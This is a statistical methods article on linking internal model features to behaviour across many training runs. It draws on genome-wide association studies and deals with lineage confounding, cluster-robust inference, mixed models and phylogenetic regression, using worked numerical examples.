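# Statistical pitfalls in linking internal features to model behaviour across many training runs

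## Association studies across training runs and their model in genetics

A neural network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them step by step until the network does its task well. Two training runs of the same network on the same data can produce models that score nearly the same on tests but differ internally and respond differently to unusual inputs. Interpretability research, which studies how such models work internally, has mostly examined one model at a time. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most work on circuits (the parts of a model that jointly carry out a computation) covers a single model and often a single saved copy of it. It is then unknown whether the finding would hold for a different random start.

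Some researchers now compare many models to find internal properties associated with a behaviour. Human geneticists have run similar studies for about two decades. In a genome-wide association study, or GWAS, they test very many genetic variants, one by one, for association with a trait such as height or a disease. Later studies could not replicate many early results on genetic associations, so geneticists developed statistical safeguards. How much of their experience applies to neural networks depends on how similar the two kinds of study are.

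### The run-by-feature table

A cross-run study starts from a table. Each row is one *training run*, meaning one training of a model from start to finish. The last column holds the *behaviour*, a measured property of the model's outputs, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. Every other column holds a *feature*, a measurable internal property of the model. Here is an invented example with four runs and two features:

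| Run | Feature A | Feature B | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 75% |

The researcher tests each feature column separately against the behaviour, usually by fitting a straight line. For feature A, the fitted line rises by 4.3 percentage points of refusal for every 0.1 increase in the feature, and the correlation is 0.99. For feature B, the correlation is −0.12. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the feature and the behaviour were unrelated. For A it is about 0.006, well under the usual threshold of 0.05. But in a table of 10,000 unrelated feature columns, more than fifty would correlate with the behaviour at least as strongly as A by chance.

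Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a real table of this sort with 270 rows in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to sort strings of parentheses into valid and invalid ones. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. The rules differ only on strings such as "())(", and the training data did not include any.

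The behaviour was the share of 1,000 such strings that a model rejected. The feature was the presence of a kind of attention head, a component that assigns weights to earlier positions in the input. A head counted if its weights separated positions that break the nesting rule from those that do not on at least 80% of the relevant strings. Li and colleagues could look for these heads using only ordinary strings, and models that had them usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar ones.

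### What goes into a feature column

The field also uses "feature" in a stricter sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. A cross-run study cannot assume this causal effect, since testing for it is part of the study's purpose. The columns in its data can hold anything measurable inside the model, such as a direction in the activations or the strength of an attention head.

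Single neurons make poor columns because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of many learned directions, called *latents*. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer vector z, with one entry per latent, and its decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h. In the standard version, training minimises

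‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the squared term measures the reconstruction error and λ sets how heavily the size of z counts against the SAE. That penalty drives most entries of z to zero, so only a few latents are active on any one input.

Since z is usually several times longer than h, there are many columns. A layer with 4,096 activation values and an SAE eight times as wide gives 32,768 latents. Each latent also takes a new value at every word of every input, so the researcher has to reduce it to one number per run, such as its average over a fixed set of prompts.

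### Four sources of rows

Rows with the least shared history come from repeating pretraining, the long first stage of training on general data, with a new *pretraining seed*. This number sets the initial weights, the data order or both. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter language model 75 times, using three seeds for each of 25 datasets. Each row requires a full pretraining run. Much larger populations exist for tiny networks. In *Model Zoos*, Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022) released 50,360 image classifiers, with up to 1,000 seeds per setting. Most of their designs have under 11,000 parameters.

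*Checkpoints*, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during a run, provide more rows of data with almost no extra work. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracks attention heads and the handling of ambiguous words through 154 checkpoints of each of nine seeds of Pythia-14M, a very small open language model. That gives 1,386 rows but only nine runs. Schürholt and colleagues accounted for this when they split their networks into training and test sets for other researchers. They kept all checkpoints from each run in the same set so that no information could leak between sets.

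A pretraining run produces a *base model*, and training that model further produces a *fine-tune*. Chang and colleagues made two fine-tunes from each of their 75 base models, for a total of 150, using the same safety training and changing only the order of the examples. All models that descend from one pretraining run form a *lineage*.

The remaining source is published models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) organizes two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face into family trees. Many of them belong to *model families*, groups from one developer that share much of their data, architecture and training method. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) call the use of such models the observational approach, with each training run as one observation. This approach saves the cost of training, but researchers can use only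 the models that developers have trained and the details they disclose, and developers often don't disclose the mix of training data.

Rows from these sources duplicate one another to very different degrees. Chang and colleagues measured how often each model failed to refuse each of a set of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. After correction for sampling noise, the results of two fine-tunes of the same base model correlated at 0.984, so on this behaviour the second fine-tune's row nearly duplicates the first. The correlation was 0.811 for models trained on the same data from different seeds, and 0.779 for models that shared neither a pretraining run nor a dataset.

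### How a genome-wide association study works

Most GWAS look at single-nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs: places in the genome where people commonly differ by one DNA letter. A SNP typically has two versions, called alleles. Everyone has two copies of each chromosome (sex chromosomes aside), so a person carries zero, one or two copies of the less common allele. The trait can be a quantity, such as blood pressure, or a yes-or-no diagnosis. For a quantity, the geneticist fits one regression per SNP:

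trait = a + b × (number of copies) + (age, sex, ancestry and other covariates) + error

and tests whether b differs from zero. A yes-or-no trait calls for logistic regression, which models the odds of having the disease in the same way. The geneticist repeats the test for every SNP on the list.

Before GWAS, researchers chose candidate genes based on physiology. Hastie, Padmanabhan and Dominiczak (2010), in *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension*, reported that no candidate-gene study had yet found a reproducible association with high blood pressure. Cross-run studies use both approaches. Li and colleagues chose attention heads based on an intuition about the task, as in a candidate-gene study, whereas a scan over every SAE latent resembles a GWAS.

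A scan needs a strict threshold because if a geneticist tests a million SNPs unrelated to the trait at the 0.05 level, about 50,000 will pass by chance. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which for a million tests gives 0.00000005, or 5 in 100 million. *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* (Dudbridge and Gusnanto, 2008) traces this figure to Risch and Merikangas, who in 1996 assumed 100,000 genes with five SNPs each and one test for each allele. The gene count is long out of date, but the threshold is still used because better methods gave similar values. The HapMap project, an international survey of common human variation, estimated 150 independent tests per 500,000 DNA letters. For a genome of three billion letters, that means 900,000 tests and a threshold of about 5.5 in 100 million.

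Dudbridge and Gusnanto made their own estimate of the significance threshold by shuffling labels. They took 2,989 British people from two control groups, labelled a random half of them "cases", tested some 359,000 SNPs and recorded the smallest p-value. Because the labels were random, any association was due to chance. They repeated this 10,000 times to find how small a p-value chance alone produces in 5% of scans, then extrapolated to a complete set of SNPs. The resulting threshold was 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, equivalent to correcting for about 693,000 independent tests. That number is specific to the human genome, and there is no agreed equivalent for a set of SAE latents.

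### What corresponds to what

| Genetics | Cross-run study |
|---|---|
| Person | Training run |
| Genetic variant | Feature |
| Trait | Behaviour |
| Ancestry | Lineage, and more loosely model family |
| Linked variants | Correlated features |

Ancestry matters because related people share genetic variants and, often, traits and circumstances. When ancestry groups differ in both a variant and a trait, the two can appear linked in the pooled sample even if neither affects the other. Geneticists call this *stratification*, and lineages can produce it among models too. *Spanner* (2026) presents a way to measure how closely language models are related from their weights alone. Comparisons within a lineage are not independent, so the paper computes its confidence intervals by resampling 34 whole lineages.

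Linked variants are neighbours on a chromosome that people tend to inherit together. Bush and Moore (2012) explain in *Chapter 11*, a tutorial on the method, that this linkage allows 500,000 to a million well-chosen SNPs to represent more than 80% of the common ones in people of European descent. For the same reason, a SNP that passes the threshold may only be correlated with the causal variant. Correlated features create the same ambiguity, but it is harder to resolve. A geneticist can usually expect the causal variant to lie near the associated SNP on the chromosome, but an SAE's latents have no comparable order, and the causal feature may be anywhere in the model.

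### Where the comparison breaks

A person's genetic variants are fixed at conception, so a trait cannot cause a variant, although an association between them may come from ancestry. In a model, however, features and behaviour are both products of training. Training changes the weights to reduce errors in the outputs, so a feature may exist because training rewarded the behaviour, or one earlier choice may have produced both. Depth is an obvious candidate for such a choice in the parenthesis study. The one-layer models never learned the nesting rule, so anything found only in deeper models would correlate with nesting across the 270 rows. Li and colleagues found that attention patterns still improved the prediction after they accounted for depth and the other training settings.

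Features are therefore closer to gene expression, the amount of product a cell makes from each gene, than to genes. Expression is partly an effect of genes. *Genome-Wide Associations of Gene Expression Variation in Humans*, a study of 60 Utah residents, found many places in the genome where variants are associated with differences in expression. Expression also responds to illness, as *Differentially expressed genes reflect disease-induced rather than disease-causing changes in the transcriptome* (Porcu, Sadler and colleagues, 2021) concludes. A feature that separates refusing from complying models may likewise be a by-product of whatever made them refuse. The training recipe, meaning the data, architecture and settings, is a better match for a genotype, and König and colleagues use recipes as the columns of their table. Recipes at least precede the outcome, but their parts still vary together,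 since newer models tend to have both a newer architecture and training data closer to the benchmarks.

Features are harder to line up across training runs than SNPs are across people. A SNP sits at a known position on a known chromosome in everyone, so its column in a geneticist's data holds the same thing in every row. SAE latents have no such fixed position. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that one can reorder and rescale an SAE's latents without changing what the SAE does, and that SAEs trained from different seeds share only part of their latents. Latent 512 in one run thus has no particular relation to latent 512 in another. Attention heads vary in position too. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that the heads most responsible for telling word senses apart are in different layers from seed to seed. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by defining their heads by what they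 attend to, wherever they are in the model. For thousands of latents without such a definition, researchers first have to match features between runs, and some features may have no match.

Cross-run studies of language models differ most from genome-wide association studies (GWAS) in sample size. Abdellaoui, Yengo and colleagues (2023) report in *15 years of GWAS discovery* that the UK Biobank, a leading source of GWAS data, has about 500,000 participants, and that the largest study of height had over five million. That study linked about 12,000 SNPs to height, most with tiny effects. Cross-run studies often have tens of independent runs or fewer. A correlation of 0.008 is enough to pass the GWAS threshold with 500,000 unrelated people, but with 30 independent runs the correlation must be about 0.81. At that threshold, a cross-run study of ordinary size can detect only very strong associations.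 If behaviours depend on many features with small effects, as height depends on many SNPs, the study will miss nearly all of them.

The remaining difference favours the study of models, because researchers can repeat a training run but not a human life. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their base models twice more from identical starting weights, with the same seed and data order. After safety training, the new models agreed with the original and with each other barely more than models from different seeds did, although the two new runs differed from each other only in small irregularities of GPU arithmetic. The seed therefore determines the outcome less firmly than the genetic comparison might suggest.

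Researchers can also test a supposed cause by changing it. Biderman and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and co-workers, who had noticed that language models develop an internal representation of syntax rather suddenly, shortly before their grammar improves. Chen and co-workers changed when the representation appeared and confirmed that it caused the improvement. In the parenthesis models, Li and colleagues switched off attention heads whose presence predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, and some types turned out to suppress the rule. The correlation was good enough for prediction but would have misled anyone who took it for the mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that works in one model may fail in the next, so researchers need to repeat it in several runs.

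## How shared lineage creates false associations, and how to correct for it

Shared lineage can create an association between a feature and a behaviour it does not affect, as shared ancestry can in genetics. We can use algebra to work out how large this false association can be.

### The size of the bias

Write the behaviour of each run as

behaviour = b × feature + lineage effect + noise

where b is the true effect of the feature, the lineage effect is the same for all models in a lineage, and the noise is unrelated to both. A researcher who ignores lineage fits a single line through all the runs. Its slope is cov(feature, behaviour) / var(feature), the covariance of the two columns divided by the variance of the feature. Putting the equation for the behaviour into this expression gives

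pooled slope = b + cov(feature, lineage effect) / var(feature)

since the noise drops out on average. The last term is the bias. It is zero if all lineages have the same average feature value, or if they all have the same lineage effect. Veller and Coop (2024), in *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding*, derive a term of the same form for human GWAS: the covariance between a person's genotype and the environmental causes of the trait, divided by the variance of the genotype.

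Suppose base models A and B each have 40 fine-tunes. The feature is high in 30 of A's fine-tunes and 10 of B's. Whether or not the feature is high, 80% of A's fine-tunes misbehave and 20% of B's do.

| Lineage | Feature | Fine-tunes | Misbehaving | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| A | Low | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| B | High | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| B | Low | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Both | High | 40 | 26 | 65% |
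| Both | Low | 40 | 14 | 35% |

Within each lineage the association is exactly zero, but in the pooled data high-feature models misbehave 30 percentage points more often. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if feature and behaviour were unrelated, is 7.2, for a p-value of about 0.007. The bias formula accounts for the whole difference. With the feature coded as 1 or 0, its variance is 0.25 and its covariance with the lineage effect (0.8 or 0.2) is 0.075, so the bias is 0.075 / 0.25 = 0.30.

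Adding more fine-tunes does not shrink the false difference, because its formula does not contain the number of runs. The difference stays at 30 points while the evidence for it appears to grow. The chi-square statistic equals the number of runs times the squared correlation, here 80 × 0.3² = 7.2. With 400 fine-tunes per base model, it would be 72, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. About 170 per base model would be enough to pass the GWAS threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Robust methods for population stratification in genome wide association studies*, likewise warn that large genetic studies are especially vulnerable, partly because a large sample probably contains some unrecognised ancestry groups.

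The same mechanism can hide a real effect. If the feature were high in 10 fine-tunes of A and 30 of B, the bias would be −30 points, and a feature that raised misbehaviour by 10 points would appear to lower it by 20.

### Overcounting related runs

If a common cause, such as a developer's choice of data, gives some base models both the feature and the misbehaviour, adding new lineages will not remove the bias. But the 30 points could also be a coincidence. Each base model may have acquired its level of the feature and its level of misbehaviour independently, and with only two base models, the same one will have the higher level of both half of the time. More lineages would average out such a coincidence. The p-value of 0.007 would still be wrong, because the chi-square test treats the 80 fine-tunes as 80 independent pieces of evidence.

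How wrong it is depends on the *intraclass correlation*, the share of a quantity's variance that lies between groups and not within them. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a formula for groups of m members each. The true variance of the slope exceeds the variance from the usual calculation by roughly

variance factor = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ(feature) × ρ(behaviour)

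where each ρ is an intraclass correlation. (Strictly, the second one refers to the errors of the regression. If the feature has no effect, these are simply the variation in the behaviour.) In the example, 0.0625 of the feature's variance of 0.25 lies between the lineages, so its intraclass correlation is 0.25. For misbehaviour the figure is 0.09 out of 0.25, or 0.36. With m = 40 the factor is about 4.5, so the 80 runs are worth about 18 independent ones. Dividing the chi-square statistic by 4.5 reduces it to 1.6, and the p-value becomes about 0.21.

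Even a small intraclass correlation matters when groups are large. Cameron and Miller describe Moulton's analysis of the earnings of 18,946 people in the United States, with an average of 387 per state. The errors had an intraclass correlation of only 0.032, but for a variable that is the same for everyone in a state, the correct variance of the estimated coefficient was 13.3 times the usual one, which makes the correct standard error 3.7 times as large. Behaviour can depend on lineage much more than earnings depend on the state. In the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, 81% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse was between pretraining runs.

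The standard variance calculation is off by a different factor for each feature, even within one dataset. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) simulates 40 groups of 10 observations, with an intraclass correlation of 0.77 for the errors. The true variance was 7.94 times the standard figure for a variable that was constant within groups, and 0.23 times the standard figure for one that differed only within groups. A scan that applies the ordinary test to every feature will therefore be too lenient with features that follow lineage and too strict with those that vary mostly among the fine-tunes of one base model.

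### Why two lineages are not worth eighteen runs

The figure of 18 is optimistic because the variance factor treats the intraclass correlations as known, but a study with two lineages has to estimate them from a single difference between two base models. With only two lineages, the average level of any feature also always correlates perfectly with the average rate of misbehaviour, either positively or negatively, because the lineage with more of the feature must misbehave either more or less than the other.

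The usual remedy for overcounting is a *cluster-robust* standard error. Here the clusters are lineages. The researcher multiplies each run's feature value (measured from the mean) by its residual, adds up these products within each lineage, and squares the sums:

estimated variance of slope = Σ over lineages (Σ within lineage feature × residual)² / (Σ over all runs feature²)²

The method allows any pattern of correlation among runs within a lineage. It works well with many lineages but can fail with two. In the example, each lineage's sum is zero, so the standard error is zero and the false slope of 0.30 looks infinitely significant.

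*When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2026) recommends calculating the standard error by leaving out one cluster at a time and measuring how much the slope changes. Leaving out either lineage here changes the slope from 0.30 to 0, which gives a standard error of 0.30. By convention, one then compares the ratio of the slope to its standard error with a t distribution that has one degree of freedom fewer than there are clusters. With two lineages, the ratio is 1 and there is one degree of freedom, so the p-value is 0.5.

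Another method, the wild cluster bootstrap, has the same limit. The researcher generates artificial datasets by flipping the signs of all residuals in a randomly chosen set of lineages, and counts how often the test statistic is as large as the real one. Cameron and Miller note that G clusters allow only 2^(G − 1) different statistics, ignoring sign. Two lineages allow two, so a researcher could conclude at most that p is below one half. A researcher needs six lineages to get p below 0.05 and 26 to get it below the GWAS threshold. For fewer than ten clusters, Cameron and Miller prefer a variant that multiplies each lineage's residuals by one of six numbers, which allows more distinct values.

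No number of lineages guarantees that these methods are safe. In simulations that Cameron and Miller report, a cluster-robust test that should give 5% false positives gave 6.8% with 30 clusters, 11.8% with ten and 20.8% with five. The rate was higher when cluster sizes were unequal, reaching 18.3% with ten clusters when half were five times as large as the rest. MacKinnon expects every method to be unreliable with 19 clusters of 500 observations and a twentieth of 10,000, whereas a twentieth cluster of only ten observations would do little harm. Collections of public models may be similarly unbalanced, with most fine-tunes descending from a few popular base models. If a feature is either present or absent in each lineage, these methods also need enough lineages with it and enough without it.

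Researchers also have to choose what counts as a cluster. Two base models from one developer may resemble each other, in which case the cluster should be the model family. MacKinnon illustrates the dilemma with schools and school districts. Clustering by school is invalid if results are correlated across schools in the same district, but clustering by district is unreliable if there are few districts.

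These methods change only the standard error and leave the estimate at 0.30. If base models get both the feature and the misbehaviour from a common cause, a study with many lineages will still report a biased slope, even though its standard error is accurate. Removing the bias requires correcting the estimate or the test itself.

### Genomic control

For a scan over many features, the simplest correction is *genomic control*. If most features are unrelated to the behaviour, their chi-square statistics should have a median of about 0.455, the value that chance produces. Stratification pushes the statistics up. The researcher computes

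λ = median of the observed statistics / 0.455

and divides every statistic by λ. Bouaziz, Ambroise and Guedj (2011), in *Accounting for Population Stratification in Practice*, name its main assumption, that the inflation is the same for all markers. In the two-lineage example this is far from true. A feature that is equally common in A and B has no inflation from lineage. The feature in the table has a statistic of 7.2, and one that is high in all of A and none of B would have 28.8. If λ came out at 2, genomic control would halve the first feature's statistic for no reason, bring the second to 3.6 (p about 0.06), and leave the third at 14.4, with a p-value of about 0.00015 for an association that may come entirely from lineage.

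Stratification can also cause false positives when λ is below 1.05, a level that geneticists usually take to mean there is no stratification. Bouaziz and colleagues simulated a mixture of two closely related Chinese populations and got a λ of 1.009. An uncorrected test of a variant with no effect still gave significantly more than 5% false positives, and dividing the test statistic by 1.009 could hardly change that rate.

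### Principal components and mixed models

More precise corrections use the pattern of relatedness among the runs. This pattern goes into a *relatedness matrix* K, a table with one row and one column per run. Geneticists usually compute it from the variants themselves:

K(i, j) = average over variants of z(i) × z(j)

where z(i) is person i's number of copies of the variant, minus the average number and divided by the standard deviation expected from how common the variant is. With a known pedigree, one can fill in the expected relatedness instead. For the 80 fine-tunes, the simplest choice is 1 for two models with the same base and 0 otherwise. Where the descent of public models is unknown, researchers can estimate relatedness from the weights.

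The principal components are the directions along which the individuals differ most. In human data they often correspond to geography. The researcher adds the first few as covariates:

behaviour = a + b × feature + c₁ × PC₁ + … + c_J × PC_J + error

A *mixed model* instead treats the inherited part of the behaviour as random. It has the form

behaviour = a + b × feature + g + error

where g has a normal distribution whose covariance between two runs is proportional to their entry in K. Closely related runs are then expected to behave alike, and their similarity counts for less as evidence about the feature.

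Schraiber, Edge and Pennell (2024), in *Unifying approaches from statistical genetics and phylogenetics for mapping phenotypes*, show how closely these methods are connected. They split K into its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, and so on, which are perpendicular directions of difference between individuals, ordered from the largest to the smallest contribution to relatedness. With x for the feature column and y for the behaviour column, both centred on zero, every estimate has the form

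b = Σ w × (v·x)(v·y) / Σ w × (v·x)²

where the sums run over the eigenvectors and the methods differ only in the weights w. Ordinary regression gives every direction a weight of 1. Adding the first J components as covariates sets their weights to 0. In the mixed model each weight is 1 / (σ²_g × d + σ²_e), where d is the eigenvalue of that direction (its contribution to relatedness), and the two variances belong to the inherited part and the error.

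In the two-lineage example, the leading direction is the contrast between A and B. The sum of x² is 20, with 5 from this contrast and 15 from differences within lineages. The sum of x × y is 6, all from the contrast. The contrast has an eigenvalue of 40, and the two variances are 0.09 and 0.16, so the mixed model's weight is 1/(40 × 0.09 + 0.16) = 1/3.76 for the contrast and 1/0.16 for everything else.

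| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 6 / (5 + 15) | 0.30 |
| First component as covariate | 0 / 15 | 0 |
| Mixed model | (6/3.76) / (5/3.76 + 15/0.16) | 0.017 |
| Mixed model with first component | 0 / (15/0.16) | 0 |

The mixed model leaves a little of the false association, well below its standard error of 0.10. How much it leaves depends on whether the lineage effect is about as large as expected from the relatedness. Schraiber and colleagues tested this with two groups of 100 whose members were related only within their group. When the predictor and the trait had diverged gradually between the groups, ordinary regression gave many false positives and the corrected methods did not. They then added an abrupt shift to one group, in both variables for the simulated species and in the environment for the simulated human populations. The mixed model gave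 more false positives as the shift grew, but adding a single eigenvector as a covariate brought them back under control. A developer who gives one base model unusually strict safety training could create a similar shift, out of proportion to the overall differences between the base models.

Principal components have the opposite weakness, because a few leading components capture the broad divisions but miss the finer ones, which the mixed model does take into account. In a simulation with 20 populations of ten people each, Schraiber and colleagues could not bring the false positive rate down to 5% by adding components to an ordinary regression. Liu and colleagues add that components may correct poorly for several separate groups, since they enter the regression as continuous quantities, and that a few outlying individuals can distort them. Lineages are separate groups, and representing 34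 of them takes up to 33 components, so when the lineages are known it is simpler to give each its own indicator column.

Geneticists often combine a mixed model with some components, and this is also useful for organisms that reproduce by copying themselves. *Skin Infection Pathogenicity Associated with a Canine Microbiome Resident*, a study of disease-causing bacteria in dogs, used a mixed model with a relatedness matrix and added the first five components of the bacterial family tree, which covered 97.5% of the tree's variance. Bacterial descent resembles fine-tuning more than human descent does, because a bacterium receives its whole genome from one parent, just as a fine-tuned model starts from all the weights of one base model.

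Yes-or-no behaviours need a further change to the model. An ordinary mixed model assumes the same error variance for every run, but the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p). At rates of 80% and 20%, the two lineages have the same variance, 0.16, but at 50% and 5% they would have variances of 0.25 and about 0.05. In *Mixed logistic regression in genome-wide association studies*, Milet, Courtin and colleagues (2020) simulated a disease in 800 real genomes from two places in Benin, 20 kilometres apart, with different disease rates. The linear mixed model gave p-values that were too small for some variants and too large for others, depending on how common the variants were in each place. A plot of all the p-values looked fine because it mixed the two errors. A mixed logistic regression, which models the log-odds of the disease, gave correct results once Milet and colleagues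 added ten components.

### Galton's problem and phylogenetic regression

Anthropologists met the same problem long before there were genome-wide studies. Francis Galton pointed out in 1889 that societies in a cross-cultural comparison are not independent cases, because they share histories of innovation and exchange (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022, *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*). This is now called Galton's problem, and it also affects comparisons of languages. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, plots each language's number of speakers against its number of distinct sounds. The two appear to have a very strong positive correlation worldwide, but within large regions the trends are weak, and some are negative. Languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds are both concentrated in Oceania, Australia and the Americas, much as the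 feature and the misbehaviour are both concentrated in lineage A.

Linguists first tried to solve the problem by sampling. Macklin-Cordes and Round describe a sample of 50 languages with at most one from each major family and each cultural area. They also describe a method that requires a pattern to appear in all five of the world's large linguistic areas. The equivalent for language models is to keep one fine-tune per base model. Sampling discards most of the data, and the remaining languages may still have older connections that nobody has discovered. Base models can also have undisclosed connections, for instance if one developer trained on text generated by another developer's model.

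Biologists began with sampling too, and then changed the statistics instead. In 1985 Felsenstein showed that tests which treat species as independent exaggerate the significance of correlations between their traits. *Phylogenetic regression* keeps all the species and uses their family tree. Its model is

trait = a + b × predictor + error, with cov(error i, error j) = σ² × T(i, j)

where T(i, j) is the length of the path that species i and j share, from the root of the tree to the point where they split. Schraiber and colleagues show that this is the mixed model again with a different relatedness matrix, so the weights above apply to it as well.

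Fine-tunes of fine-tunes form such a tree, and T could be the amount of training two models share. The standard version assumes *Brownian motion*, in which a trait changes by small random steps at a constant rate along every branch. This is questionable for models, because a short period of safety training can change a model's refusal rate more than a much longer period of pretraining. A model made by merging two others has two parents, so it does not fit on a single tree.

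Adding eigenvectors to the phylogenetic regression can partly protect it against sudden changes. Schraiber and colleagues tried this on data from 18 species of fungi, which earlier researchers had searched for pairs of genes whose activity evolved together. As they added eigenvectors, fewer pairs were significant, but up to about eight eigenvectors, a growing share of those pairs had proteins known to bind to each other. This suggests that the correction removed mostly false associations. Researchers who study language models could do a similar check if they had features whose effects on the behaviour they had already confirmed by other means.

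### Comparisons within families

All these corrections depend on some description of how the runs are related. Geneticists can avoid this by comparing siblings. For two fine-tunes of one base model, subtracting one equation from the other gives

difference in behaviour = b × difference in feature + difference in noise

With many fine-tunes per base model, the researcher subtracts the lineage average from both columns and fits a line to what remains. This cancels the lineage effect, whatever its size or cause, and gives the same slope as including an indicator column for each lineage. In the example the slope is 0 / 15 = 0, which is correct. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, such indicators also remove the correlation within groups that a simple random group effect produces. Other correlations can remain, for example between fine-tunes that share a dataset.

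The comparison loses precision because it uses only the feature's variation within lineages, which is 75% of its total variance in the example. For a feature with an intraclass correlation of 0.95, that share would be 5%.

Even then, the within-family estimate may differ from the feature's effect. Veller and Coop worked out what population and family studies of human genes estimate. In a population study, the estimate for a variant includes its own effect, the effects of nearby variants, the effects of any other variants that tend to occur with it anywhere in the genome, the effects of the parents' genes on the child's surroundings, and any environmental differences that go along with the variant. For a number of traits, especially social and behavioural ones, within-family estimates are substantially smaller, and Veller and Coop think standard corrections have probably been insufficient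 for at least some of them.

Family studies remove most of this confounding because which of a parent's two copies a child receives is random. Veller and Coop's formula multiplies the contribution of every other variant by 1 − 2c, where c is the chance that the reshuffling of chromosomes separates that variant from the one being studied when a parent passes them on. For variants on different chromosomes, c is one half and the contribution is zero, but contrary to the common view, other variants on the same chromosome can still bias a family-based estimate. In most of the human cases that Veller and Coop modelled, the bias was small for any single variant, though it can accumulate when researchers add up many variants to predict a trait.

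Fine-tuning does not assign features to models at random, as inheritance does with genes among siblings. All the fine-tunes start with the same weights, and their differences come from further training, which can change many features at once. If a developer adds coding data to some fine-tunes and the data changes both a feature and the refusal rate, the two will be associated within the lineage even if neither affects the other. Other features can therefore still confound the comparison, whereas genes on different chromosomes do not confound one another in a sibling study. Comparing models within a lineage removes confounding from the base model, but it protects less against other confounding than a sibling study does.

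### Features that are constant within lineages

Now suppose the feature is high in all 40 fine-tunes of A and in none of B's. High-feature models misbehave 80% of the time and the others 20%, a difference of 60 points with a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻⁸. None of the corrections can establish how much of this difference is due to the feature.

The feature does not vary within any lineage, so the family comparison gives 0 / 0. The regression with the first component as a covariate also gives 0 / 0, because that component and the feature are the same column apart from scale. Genomic control reduces the test statistic but does not show what caused it. The mixed model gives 0.60, which is the uncorrected difference, because the weights cancel when only one direction is left. Its standard error is 0.43, and would still be 0.42 with 1,000 fine-tunes per base model. The estimate is unbiased only if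 the lineage effects are unrelated to the feature, which is the assumption in doubt.

More lineages would allow a fair test of the association. With ten base models that have the feature and ten that do not, a researcher can compare 20 lineage averages, and the effective sample size is 20 however many fine-tunes there are. But any other property that separates the same two sets of base models would fit the data equally well. This limit affects many features researchers would like to study, since light fine-tuning may leave much of what a model learned in pretraining nearly unchanged. To separate the feature's effect from those of the other properties, researchers need to vary the feature within a lineage.

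### The case of human height

Corrections can also fail when the data contain enough information. From 2012 on, several groups of geneticists reported that natural selection had made northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. They calculated average genetic scores for different populations from estimates of each variant's effect on height, which came largely from a collaboration called GIANT. Variants that increase height seemed to be systematically more common in the north. GIANT had combined 79 studies, covering 253,288 people in total, and each study had corrected for ancestry with principal components.

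Two papers repeated the analysis with effects estimated from the UK Biobank. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) found that the evidence for selection was much weaker or absent. Most earlier papers that reported strong evidence had p-values below 10⁻⁵, while those from the UK Biobank were generally above 10⁻³. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019) compared the effects with a measure of recent natural selection at each variant. Variants more strongly associated with height showed more sign of selection when the effects came from GIANT, with a correlation of 0.078, but the correlation was only about 0.009 in magnitude and not significant when they came from the UK Biobank.

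The two sets of height estimates were otherwise very similar, with a genetic correlation of 0.94. The problem was that GIANT had small errors in a consistent direction, so variants more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have estimated effects on height that were slightly too high. These errors hardly mattered for a single variant, but they accumulated in genetic scores that summed the effects of many variants. Sohail and colleagues suggest that some of the 79 studies were too small to detect and correct the ancestry differences among their participants. Results based only on the most strongly associated variants were more consistent between the two sources. For cross-run studies, the corresponding risk is greatest when a score predicts misbehaviour by summing thousands of weakly associated SAE latents, because each may slightly reflect the same lineage difference.

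Berg and colleagues concluded that the UK Biobank gave a different result mainly because its sample was more uniform, rather than because of a better correction for ancestry. They analysed its British sample without any such correction and still found no sign of selection across the range of variants. When the sample included people of other European ancestry, a weak signal returned even with a mixed model, which may mean that some stratification remained.

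Earlier researchers had also checked the GIANT result against a study of siblings, which should have been immune to stratification, and had found the same signs of selection. But a software bug had let population differences into the published sibling estimates, and the signal also largely disappeared from the corrected sibling figures released in 2018. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, a later and separate sibling analysis, again found evidence of selection for height, with a correlation of 0.012 within families and 0.022 in the population as a whole.

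## Testing thousands or millions of features at once

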